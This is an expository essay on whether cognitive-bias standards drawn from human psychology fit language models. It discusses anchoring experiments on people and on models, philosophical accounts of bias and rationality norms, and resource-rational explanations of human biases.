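# Whether human cognitive-bias standards should apply to AI reasoning systems

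## What a cognitive bias is, and how a language model produces an answer

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rationality in judgment or choice. Psychologists have catalogued these biases since the early 1970s, nearly all from experiments on people, and they explain many of them by the limits of human memory, time and communication. In the last few years, researchers have run the same experiments on AI systems, mainly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the systems' answers closely resemble human errors. But these systems have different limits from people, and researchers disagree about whether the human list of biases, or the standards behind it, fits them.

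Anchoring is the effect of an earlier number or suggestion, called the anchor, on a later estimate, beyond any information it gives about the answer. In a classic experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. One common measure of anchoring divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors, which here gives 20/55, or about 0.36. A value of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

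Irrelevant numbers can also shift a language model's answers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models 100 factual questions, each with nine answer options. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine that mentioned an irrelevant number. Their control replaced the number with a string of X's of the same length. In all four models, low numbers moved the average answer down and high numbers moved it up. In the most affected model, these shifts were 14% and 20% of the range of options.

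In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of text. They modelled the test on a human study in which a dice total of 9 instead of 3 raised the mean sentence for an offender from 5.28 to 7.81 months. When one line of Jev's input reported a total of 9 instead of 3, its implied sentence rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months, roughly an eighth of the human shift.

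That comparison is less exact than it looks. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 effect sizes from human studies, finds a large average effect (about 0.8 standard deviations), but a smaller effect, or none, for numbers that people merely see in passing. The slot-machine and dice sentences present numbers in this way, because the prompt doesn't include a request to compare anything with them. A model whose answers shift with these numbers may be showing an effect that people mostly do not.

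### From evidence of heuristics to a name for error

Whether the machine's shift should be called a "bias" depends on the purpose of the term, which has changed. Tversky and Kahneman wanted to know how people judge probabilities and quantities, not to list human failings. They concluded that people rely on heuristics, shortcuts that save effort and are usually accurate. This was hard to prove because when a shortcut gives the right answer, an observer cannot tell it from a full calculation. When the shortcut fails, the two give different answers. Tversky and Kahneman compared this with eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, so they overestimate distances in poor visibility, and that error is evidence that they rely on sharpness.

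Their experiment with engineers and lawyers illustrates the method. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each described an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before it multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both sets of participants read the same sketches, so this factor is the same for both, and the first set's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the second's. The two sets gave essentially the same answers, as people would if they judged by resemblance alone. Participants who got no sketch used the proportions correctly, so ignorance of how to use them is a poor explanation for the result.

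Researchers first treated errors as evidence of the heuristics that produced them. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher Thorstad describes how they later began to study biases in their own right, and "bias" came to mean any departure from the norm, whatever process caused it. For example, Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from a number they have just seen, such as one on a wheel of fortune, and adjust too little. Thorstad reports that for two decades, studies that traced people's thinking step by step found no sign of this process in the early experiments. Psychologists dropped the explanation for those cases but still call the effect anchoring.

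A charge of bias requires a norm and a systematic departure from it. Explaining the error, or predicting where it will recur, also requires knowing its cause.

The norm is easy to get wrong. House buyers offer more when the listing price is higher, and Thorstad sees nothing wrong with that, because listing prices carry information about value; anchoring is a bias only when a number has more influence than its relevance warrants. The same doubt applies to some results from language models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that anchors had no effect on the median answers of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to general-knowledge questions. When the questions concerned invented quantities, the model returned the anchor almost unchanged, with an anchoring index between 0.90 and 1.01. The anchor was the only information in the prompt, so using it was arguably rational,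 a point conceded in the paper, even though the result looks like extreme anchoring.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same number twice, once as the output of a random generator and once as a figure from a reliable source. A model can reasonably take the second into account, but the first should not affect its answer. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the index of the random number's influence was still about 0.95 (on a logarithmic scale), while for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was small. These are descriptive averages, and a small index may only mean that the model had already learned the right answer in training and had no use for either number.

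A departure must also be systematic to count as a bias, so one odd answer is not enough. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 500 responses for each dice total from 2 to 12. Jev's mean sentence fell between totals of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 upward. Anchoring predicts the rise but doesn't explain the fall. A machine's error also may not have the same cause as a human's. One current account treats human anchoring as a sensible way to save mental effort, which would explain a machine's error only if the machine had comparable effort to save.

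### Bounded rationality and the quarrel over norms

The idea that limits matter to rationality is older than the research on biases. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, objected to economists' picture of a person who knows every option and calculates the best. He argued that real people have little time, partial information and limited ability to calculate, and that they often search only until they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. He called his account bounded rationality, and later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor.

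Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied a few terms and guessed the rest. Judged by arithmetic, they did badly, but that doesn't settle how well a person should be expected to do in five seconds.

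From the start, some critics suspected that the fault lay with the psychologists' norms. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that norms of reasoning rest on the considered intuitions of ordinary people. If so, experiments can reveal lapses in people's reasoning, or mistakes by the experimenter, but they cannot show that people lack the ability to reason. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that statisticians disagree on whether a single event has a probability at all, so psychologists cannot mark an answer wrong by one school's rule as if that rule were undisputed. He also argued that labels such as "representativeness" were too vague to predict much. Kahneman and Tversky replied that asking about frequencies, which avoids the single-event problem, reduces some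 of the errors but does not eliminate them.

Whether a choice counts as an error depends on the norm used to judge it, as a card puzzle called the Wason selection task shows. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logically correct choice is the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two can break the rule. Far fewer than one person in ten chooses those cards, and most people turn the ace and the two. In a model that Thorstad describes, the psychologists Oaksford and Chater assumed that people want to learn whether aces and twos tend to go together, and that they treat both as rare. On those assumptions, the ace and the two are the most informative cards to turn, so the common choice is good inquiry.

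In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence on whether the textbook answers are the right standard. A person can miss the textbook answer because of a momentary lapse or too little computing capacity, because the experimenter applied the wrong norm, or because the person understood the task differently. Errors from lapses should be random, while errors from limited capacity should correlate with general ability. Stanovich and West therefore compared students' answers on the standard tasks with their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. On most tasks, higher scorers gave the textbook answer more often, which supports the textbook norm. On a few, including some base-rate problems, they did not, which gives reason to doubt the norm. The textbook norms therefore can't be accepted or rejected as a group, and anyone who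 uses them to test machines faces the same disputes.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict the next token of text. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a few digits. Software splits the text into tokens before the network receives it. The word "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so when a model miscounts the r's in the word, the error is closer to one of perception than of reasoning (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025, *Deflating Deflationism*).

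A forward pass is one run of the network. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers (28 in the Qwen models that Owusu and colleagues tested, 32 in the Llama models), and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If z is the score of a token t, the probability of t is p(t) = exp(z) / Σ exp(z′), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Because the pick is usually partly random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

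An anchor changes these scores before the model produces an answer. Owusu and colleagues subtracted the score of the option that matched the anchor from the score of the correct option. The exponential of that difference gives the odds of the correct option against the anchored one, so a smaller difference means lower odds for the correct option. In the Llama model without instruction training, high anchors lowered the difference by 0.31 on average, and a drop of that size multiplies the odds by about 0.73. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which also worked with probabilities, found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, though their size varied widely between models.

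A model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, the question, the irrelevant sentence and any part of the answer already written. It keeps nothing between separate calls unless software feeds the earlier text back in. Jhang could therefore give the same model the same item with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor, starting fresh each time, whereas Tversky and Kahneman needed a new group of people for each number on the wheel.

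A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is, so it has to produce more tokens to do more steps of calculation. It can do this by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. That text goes into the context window, and later passes can build on it much as a person builds on notes.

Training a model to predict ordinary text produces a base model, which continues a prompt and may or may not answer it. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. These later stages can strengthen or weaken a bias. In Owusu and colleagues' experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted more than its base version for both low and high anchors, while the tuned Llama model shifted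 more than its base version for low anchors and less for high ones.

Reasoning models get further training, often on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Users can often set how much of it the model writes, or turn it off. Jhang ran Qwen3-8B with this "thinking" off and the two stronger models at a medium setting. The models also differ in size and training, so the gap between their anchoring scores does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

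### Three meanings of "bias"

In everyday talk about AI, "bias" mostly means unfair treatment of social groups. This differs from cognitive bias, although one study may test for both. Of the 41,500 responses that Imperatrice and colleagues collected from Jev, 25,000 came from a pricing task in which only the customer's name, or stated ethnicity and gender, changed. A system could quote everyone the same fair price and still let the roll of two dice influence its estimates.

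Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean an estimator's expected error, which is the average of its estimates over many samples minus the true value. The term doesn't imply a fault. An estimator's mean squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, so an estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a lower error (5) than an unbiased one with a variance of 9. Gigerenzer has often stressed that bias in this sense can be a benefit. Estimates can also show a cognitive bias without being statistically biased. If high and low anchors appear equally often and shift estimates by the same amount, the errors cancel and the estimates are unbiased on average, even though an irrelevant number has distorted every one of them.

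### What an evaluator has to settle

Suppose a developer must decide how to respond to the Jev result, in which a different roll of the dice changed the prison sentence by 0.3 months. She would ask these questions in roughly this order.

1. Does any standard of rationality apply to the system itself, or only to the people who build and use it?
2. Why do people make this error, and does that cause exist in the machine?
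3. What limits does the machine have of its own, and what did its training reward?
4. Which standard suits the job? She could ask for answers that fit together logically, for accuracy in the cases the system will actually meet, for the best use of its limited computation, or just for a smaller error than a judge's.
5. Was the test fair to a system of this kind, or did something other than the ability under test produce the failure?
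6. If the error resembles the human one, how much does the resemblance reveal about what produced it?
7. Should she correct the bias, accept it or keep it?

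## Does any standard of rationality apply to an AI system?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use "irrational" only for things that break norms of rationality that apply to them. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational. A toaster that burns the bread is faulty, but they call it arational because no norm of reasoning applies to it. If Jev is like the toaster, "irrational" is the wrong word for what the dice do to its sentences, however bad the sentences are. Whether "biased" is also the wrong word depends on what a bias is, which philosophers disagree about.

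### Is a bias always a fault?

Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that a bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The same account covers coins and referees. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands heads as often as tails, but nobody blames the coin. A referee who favours one team departs from impartiality, which Kelly considers a genuine norm, so calling the referee biased is a criticism. Kishore (2024) explains in a review of *Bias* that Kelly contrasts genuine norms with conventional or statistical ones, so merely being unusual is not a bias.

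Kelly's account seems to cover too much. He himself raises the case of someone who always makes the same mistake in long division. This person departs systematically from a standard, yet few people would call him biased. Another review of *Bias*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, adds the case of a basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams and seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the theoretically useful notion near the everyday one, and he accepts some departures from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The objection is weaker for cognitive biases, because psychologists already use "bias" for systematic mistakes in logic and probability.

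A harder question for language models is which norms are genuine. People once believed that the sun goes around the earth, and their evidence supported this. According to the *Notre Dame* review, Kelly would count such a belief as biased because it departs from a norm of accuracy. The reviewer replies that the genuine norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, which these people did. A model that repeats a falsehood common in its training text is biased by the norm of accuracy, but it may not be biased by the norm of fitting the evidence, provided that training text counts as evidence.

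Johnson (2024) argues in *Varieties of Bias* that a bias need not be a fault. Evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, so something has to favor one of them. The eye, for instance, receives a flat image that many scenes could have produced. The visual system works on the assumption that light comes from above, so people see a disc shaded at the bottom as a bump rather than a hollow. That assumption is usually right on land, but a deep-sea animal that lived above glowing cracks in the sea floor would do better with the opposite one. Johnson counts as a bias any tendency whose function is to take a system from inconclusive evidence to a single best guess.

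Different mechanisms can perform that function. In Johnson's example, three graduate programmes reject a woman who wants to study mathematics. One evaluator has written books claiming that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. Another believes in equality but still finds her less suitable. The third is a computer program that learned from the records of past students, in which most of the successful students are men. All three get from "woman" to "unsuitable", and Johnson can call them all biased without first deciding whether a program can be irrational. She then needs another theory to separate harmful biases from useful ones, and suggests Kelly's. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases are not best understood as ways of coping with open evidence. A plausible example is a teacher who marks down a pupil he dislikes, with the correct answers in front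 of him.

The choice between these accounts affects how much the developer can conclude from a test result. A case file doesn't settle the right sentence, and Jev may choose one partly by giving weight to every number in its input. If further tests confirmed this, Johnson's account would let the developer call the tendency a bias immediately, but she would still have to ask whether it does harm. It might be useful overall, since the numbers in most files are there because they matter. On Kelly's account, she could call Jev biased in the way a coin is, by naming a standard that its answers systematically miss. To mean this as a criticism, she would have to show that a genuine norm applies to Jev.

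She would also have to say which norm, because following one can mean violating another. Kishore mentions developers who deliberately skew a healthcare algorithm's training data to offset racial bias in society. The algorithm then departs from the original data to be fairer, and readers told only that it is "biased" would not know whether to object.

### Four places where a bias can sit

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad adopts four components of bias that Johnson distinguished in earlier work. An input, such as a biased belief, combines with a construct, the states and processes that handle it, such as a stereotype. Together they produce an output, which is a judgment, and someone may then perform an act based on it. For example, if Jev had learned from the records of unusually harsh courts, its inputs would be biased. The construct is whatever lets a dice total count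 towards the sentence, the output is the implied sentence, and the act would be a prison term that a court imposed as a result.

Biased inputs, outputs and acts each call for a different investigation. Imperatrice and colleagues measured Jev's outputs. The developer would have to audit the training data to find a biased input, and track what people do with the answers to find a biased act. Thorstad leaves inputs and acts aside because the need for representative data is already familiar and most of the studies he discusses do not track what people do with a model's answers.

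The construct is the hardest part to identify, because different processes can connect the same input to the same output. Johnson describes two ways to infer "he is dangerous" from "this is a man". One assumes that men share an essence that makes them dangerous, while the other uses a statistical regularity and assumes nothing about causes. An observer who saw only the judgments could not tell the two processes apart, though they might respond very differently to new information. Kelly points out that a biased process can also produce an unbiased outcome, so unbiased answers do not show that the process behind them is unbiased.

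### Borrowing the human norm

Many philosophers doubt that any norms apply to language models. They argue that only an agent of some kind can be at fault in its reasoning, and that a model may lack what this requires, such as consciousness, voluntary control or a real understanding of norms. Thorstad sidesteps this argument with what he calls a surrogate account, which defines a cognitive bias in a language model as something that would be a cognitive bias in a human. Because norms do apply to humans, the account can be used without first settling whether the model is an agent.

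He illustrates this with another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants saw a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors, and afterwards recalled it as containing more women than men. If this shows a bias towards whatever comes easily to mind, then a model that gives the same wrong answer "under similar conditions" has the bias too, whether or not it has a mind.

Under the surrogate account, an evaluator can't reach a verdict without first specifying which human, in which situation, stands in for the machine. The participants had to answer from memory, but a model usually has the whole list in its context window. The closer human comparison may be someone who still has the list in hand, and that person's mistake would look more like carelessness.

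Once she has done that, she can use the account to find a system irrational as well as to defend it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard that a disease was likely to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group learned how many people each programme would save, and the other learned how many would die. Both groups were choosing between the same two programmes, but they preferred different ones. Talboy and Fuller found the same pattern in language models in 2023. Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, accepts that models show good evidence of this framing effect and that it is undesirable, although he explains away several other alleged biases.

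Another worry is that norms do apply to language models but differ radically from human norms, so a human stand-in would bring in the wrong standard. Thorstad replies that anyone who believes this should also think that looking for familiar human biases is a poor way to study models. Researchers who allege such biases would then lose most of the motivation for their project, and he sets the worry aside.

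This reply works against those researchers, because they cannot fault a model by human norms while holding that human norms do not apply to it. But the developer, who is not defending their project, wants to know what to make of Jev. If the worry is right, the reply gives her no verdict and no norm to replace the human one. Nor does it show that the worry is wrong, since many researchers could be pursuing a badly motivated project.

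The reply also ignores the possibility that people and machines share some norms but not others. Both might need to be consistent, while allowances for human limits might apply only to people. A person who misjudges a long product in five seconds has an excuse, but the surrogate account, strictly applied, would also excuse a machine that had ample means to work out the answer. The account can therefore be too lenient as well as too harsh. An evaluator can use it to test the claim that a model has a human bias, and can reject that claim where a human who answered the same way would have done nothing wrong. But she can't use it to show that human norms are the right ones for the machine.

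### When a language model can be incoherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask which norms apply to a language model in its own right. They set aside the thin sense of "rational" in which any system that does its job is rational, and ask about internal states, as people do when they judge one another's beliefs. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they think this is not enough for belief. Someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it. A belief is defective if it is false, and this standard of correctness distinguishes beliefs from other representations.

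A base model only predicts text, so its internal states need only help with prediction. A false but simple picture of the world would work as well as a true one if it made the text easier to predict. According to this argument, truth is therefore not the standard for these states, so they are not beliefs, and base models are generally arational.

When human raters reward truthful answers, preference training shapes a model's internal states partly by what they contribute to truth, so truth can become a standard for those states. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera might have the same effect by tying the states to what the model perceives, as might training text that developers chose for its truth. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument depends on what the states are for.

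In their conclusion they treat models with preference training as covered, but their argument supports a narrower claim. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise, and when they reward truth, they reward what they themselves believe, a difficulty the paper acknowledges but leaves open. The argument gives no grounds for attributing beliefs to a model whose later training taught it only a question-and-answer format. Owusu and colleagues found anchoring in both base and instruction-tuned models. On this view, anchoring breaks no norm of rationality in the base models, but it might in the tuned models if their tuning rewarded truth.

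The relevant norms are coherence norms, which require beliefs to fit together. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should contain none. A base model learns to imitate text that is full of contradictions, so a coherent model would imitate it poorly. But the norms apply to a model meant to give true answers just as they apply to people, because at least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false.

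Beliefs also vary in strength, or credence, and a language model gives probabilities to tokens, not to claims about the world. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. They add up the probabilities of every answer that agrees, call the sum as(p), and do the same for every answer that disagrees, ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

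cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, other ways of agreeing 0.1, all ways of disagreeing 0.1, and evasions the remaining 0.2. Its credence is the probability of agreeing divided by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing, which is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Dividing by this total keeps evasions from counting as doubt. The definition leaves out answers such as "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's professed certainty matches its credence is a separate test of coherence.

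The measure infers a model's beliefs from its answers, so habits of answering also affect the result. For a model that tends to agree, it might give a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, and the formula cannot distinguish inconsistent beliefs from this tendency. Hofweber and colleagues restrict the account to "revealed belief" and concede that it fails for a model that can lie.

Credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation break the laws of probability, which require the two to add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for why this matters. One can score credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so that a lower score is better. Credences of 0.8 and 0.5 score 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29 if the claim is true and 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89 if it is false. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would score 0.245 and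 0.845, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability, is closer to the truth whether the claims turn out true or false. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, and the argument has no premise about consciousness or free will.

An evaluator who accepts all this and knows that a model's training rewarded truth may call its contradictory answers a failure of rationality, not just a nuisance. She could not say this of a base model. It is also unclear whether she could say it of the dice effect, even if Jev turned out to be the right kind of system. These coherence norms concern beliefs that a system has at the same time, but the sentence Jev gives after a high roll conflicts only with the lower one it gives in a separate run. Although Jev produced both figures,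 it is hard to say which of them, if either, is its belief about the case.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think that norms for changing beliefs apply to present language models. Bayesians hold that people should revise their credences by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. People get evidence from perception or from what others tell them, and Hofweber and colleagues find no clear equivalent in a language model. Their view seems too strict, since a prompt can inform a model much as a speaker informs a listener. Still, a test of base rates can avoid the issue by checking only whether a model's credences are consistent at one time. An evaluator can ask for all the probabilities in the engineers-and-lawyers problem together and check that they satisfy Bayes' rule.

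A model may also be under two conflicting requirements, because its early training requires it to match incoherent text and its later training requires it to be truthful and hence coherent. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model that contradicts itself has failed at rationality or succeeded at learning its data. They see no way to tell with existing models, because nobody controlled the training text for consistency and checking so much text afterwards is impractical. They propose to train models from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they can measure. In early results, a model's internal probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training data. They take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms have an effect, although a system that only copied text would produce the same result.

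The conflict does more to explain a contradiction than to help judge it. Someone who asks a deployed system for medical advice does not care whether it faithfully reproduces the disagreements of the internet. Fidelity to the text was a means of building the system, and it does not excuse giving her contradictory advice.

### Holding the output to the user's norm

Some critics think that language models only simulate reasoning. If they are right, there is no reasoning process to assess, and a charge of bias can apply only to the models' output. Thorstad allows for this reading of his own argument.

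Grzankowski and colleagues show why critics cannot safely infer, as they commonly do, that a model lacks an ability because it fails in strange ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or smaller language models often did the same. Nobody concludes that the people are incapable of checking a fact, so the failure alone does not show that the models are. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to chatbots, in an undemanding sense of those words, until they have a good reason to stop. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who call models "just" next-token predictors without specifying which ability is missing. Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*,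 call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a machine's way of solving a problem because it is not the human way.

None of this proves that models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which more test results alone are unlikely to settle.

The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high has no beliefs, but a doctor who needs true temperatures has good reason to reject it because it fails her standard. Similarly, a judge should not let dice influence a sentence, and if she relies on Jev, that duty extends to what she takes from it. Grzankowski and colleagues offer a definition that fits this approach. They keep the term "cognitive bias" for convenience, but they would accept reading it as an unexpected, systematic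 deviation from the best performance on a task, without assuming that anything cognitive is going on.

On this view, an evaluator may measure Jev's dice effect, call it a defect, demand a correction, refuse to buy the system, or hold the people who built or chose it responsible. But she cannot conclude that Jev reasoned badly or that it uses the same shortcut as people. Her verdict that the effect is a defect also applies only to a particular use. A psychologist using a model to stand in for human participants would want it to show human anchoring, and would consider a version without the effect defective. The claim that an output is biased has no definite meaning unless a use is specified.

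Describing a machine as reasoning badly can still help researchers, even while the question about belief stays open. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the problem to the one social scientists have long faced with strange behaviour in other cultures. It recommends their pragmatic and pluralist methods for deciding when to call behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better. Jev's developer would therefore try both descriptions. If "gives too much weight to irrelevant evidence" correctly predicts how Jev will respond to a docket number or a street address, she has good grounds for using that description. If the sentence rises only when the digit 9 appears, an explanation in terms of tokens will be more useful to her, and calling Jev irrational adds nothing to it.

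## Which human biases come from human limits

If people anchor because they have limited time and effort for thinking, that explains Jev's dice effect only if Jev has a similar limit. Many explanations of human bias rely on such limits, but not all on the same one, and some biases may have nothing to do with limits.

### Time, computation and communication

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that human intelligence has its particular form because people have little time, a single brain, and no way to copy its contents into someone else's. These limits make one another worse, because a short life leaves less time for computing and a person cannot easily use other brains to make up for it.

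People have limited time, so they must learn from limited data. To survive, they must be able to recognise a tiger without first seeing thousands of examples, and they have well under a million hours in which to learn everything they know. Learning from so little requires strong inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusion. How much data a machine can learn from depends mostly on its builder's budget. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. At the same speaking rate, and counting each token as a word as he does, a million hours of speech would contain only 9 billion tokens.

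People have only one brain to compute with, so they break problems into parts. Computers have found the shortest solution to a Rubik's cube from every starting position, and none takes more than 20 moves, but the solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. They go wrong nearly every time if the standard is the shortest path, but their methods suit what a brain can store and carry out. A developer who can add hardware has less need of such methods. Griffiths thinks this is why some moves by Go programs looked alien to experts, who could find no intermediate goal behind them. Those moves led to small advantages many moves later.

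Because people cannot copy what they know into each other's heads, they need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. Machines can transfer data and even half-finished computations directly. Griffiths points out that losing a system may not matter much if it has already sent its experience to another copy of itself.

Griffiths does not count memory as a separate limit, but an account of biases should, because a notebook helps people remember without making them think faster. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling and colleagues (2021) note that people forget much of what they learn and can consciously process only about 10 to 50 bits per second. They call that figure the capacity of working memory, but it measures how fast people process information, not how much they can hold. Communication is a separate limit, because people can exchange only what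 they can express in language and gestures. In the experiment with the famous actresses, giving participants the list back would have removed the memory limit, while extra time to think might not have helped.

Machines sometimes face human limits too. A program that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few examples, and a self-driving car has to decide quickly. A distant space probe with little power and a slow radio link faces all three of Griffiths's limits, and he expects such a system to have more in common with people. Whether a limit applies depends on the system and its job.

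Griffiths mainly explains abilities, such as fast learning, and discusses bias only briefly. He says limited computation forces people to rely on heuristics, which lead to errors. This isn't enough to predict which errors people will make or how large they will be.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer a way to work this out. Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and it ignores how long the action takes to find. Lieder and Griffiths rank ways of reaching a decision instead. In simplified form, a heuristic h is worth

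value(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)].

Here u(result) is how good the resulting judgment or decision is, E is the average over the cases a person may meet, and the cost is what the brain could otherwise have done with the time and resources that h uses. The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest value among those the brain can carry out. People do not have to calculate this themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood and later learning have already done most of the selecting, so a person facing a decision can just apply a simple rule.

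To use the method, a researcher describes the task, guesses which mental operations people can use and how much time and effort each takes, works out the best strategy from those guesses, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she revises her guesses and tries again.

When time is limited, the best strategy often produces a familiar bias. Suppose one button pays off 70% of the time and another 30%. Always pressing the first wins 70% of the time, but people tend to press it on only about 70% of trials, which wins 58%. Someone who imagined one trial before each choice and pressed the button that won in it would do the same. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Vul and colleagues in which imagining one trial gives the best rate of reward if acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Higher stakes justify imagining more trials, and people move towards always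 choosing the better option when researchers pay them more.

Limits on attention may explain other errors. A person who can consider only a few variables should leave out the ones that matter least. The economist Xavier Gabaix has derived several known biases from this idea, including the neglect of base rates that Tversky and Kahneman found in their experiment with descriptions of engineers and lawyers.

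### Anchoring as thinking that stops early

Lieder (2020), in a summary of his doctoral thesis, likewise argues that anchoring and availability bias reflect a rational use of limited time and mental resources. Availability bias is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

The anchoring model that Lieder and Griffiths describe starts from the anchor and improves the estimate by small random changes. *Pause before action*, which applies the model to a visual task, explains that a change is more likely to be accepted if it leads to a more probable number. Changes to less probable numbers are sometimes accepted too. After enough steps, the estimates reflect only what the person believes, not the anchor. But every step takes time, and later steps achieve less than earlier ones, so it is better to stop while the anchor still has some influence.

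A simpler version with made-up numbers shows how the computational effort of each step determines the size of the bias. An estimate starts 40 units from the truth, each step removes 20% of the remaining gap, and thinking stops when the next step would reduce the gap by too little to justify the effort. After n steps the gap is 40 × 0.8ⁿ, and one more step would reduce it by 8 × 0.8ⁿ. If a step must reduce the gap by at least one unit to be worth the effort, thinking stops after 10 steps, 4.3 units from the truth. If a reduction of 0.01 is enough, it stops after 30 steps, 0.05 units from the truth. Two people who started 40 units above and 40 units below the truth would end up 8.6 units apart in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Reducing the effort per step, without changing the strategy, would therefore almost remove the bias, lowering the anchoring index from about 0.11 to about 0.001.

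In this example the steps lead to the truth, but in the full model they lead only to what the thinker believes. People who estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe without an anchor averaged about 950, but the correct year is 451. More thinking would move an anchored estimate towards 950, so a low anchor might even leave people closer to the truth. Abundant computation can therefore remove an anchor's effect without correcting errors that come from a lack of knowledge.

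Researchers tested the model by fitting it to earlier experiments. In one, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked people to estimate 15 quantities, using low and high anchors taken from the range of estimates that other people had given without an anchor. The average anchoring index was about 0.48 for people and 0.53 for the model. This close match is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers had fitted the size of a step and the penalty for taking one to the same data. The model also partly reproduced which questions produced more anchoring (a correlation of 0.62). This is better evidence, because the model's differences between questions depended on how uncertain people were about each quantity, which the researchers had measured separately.

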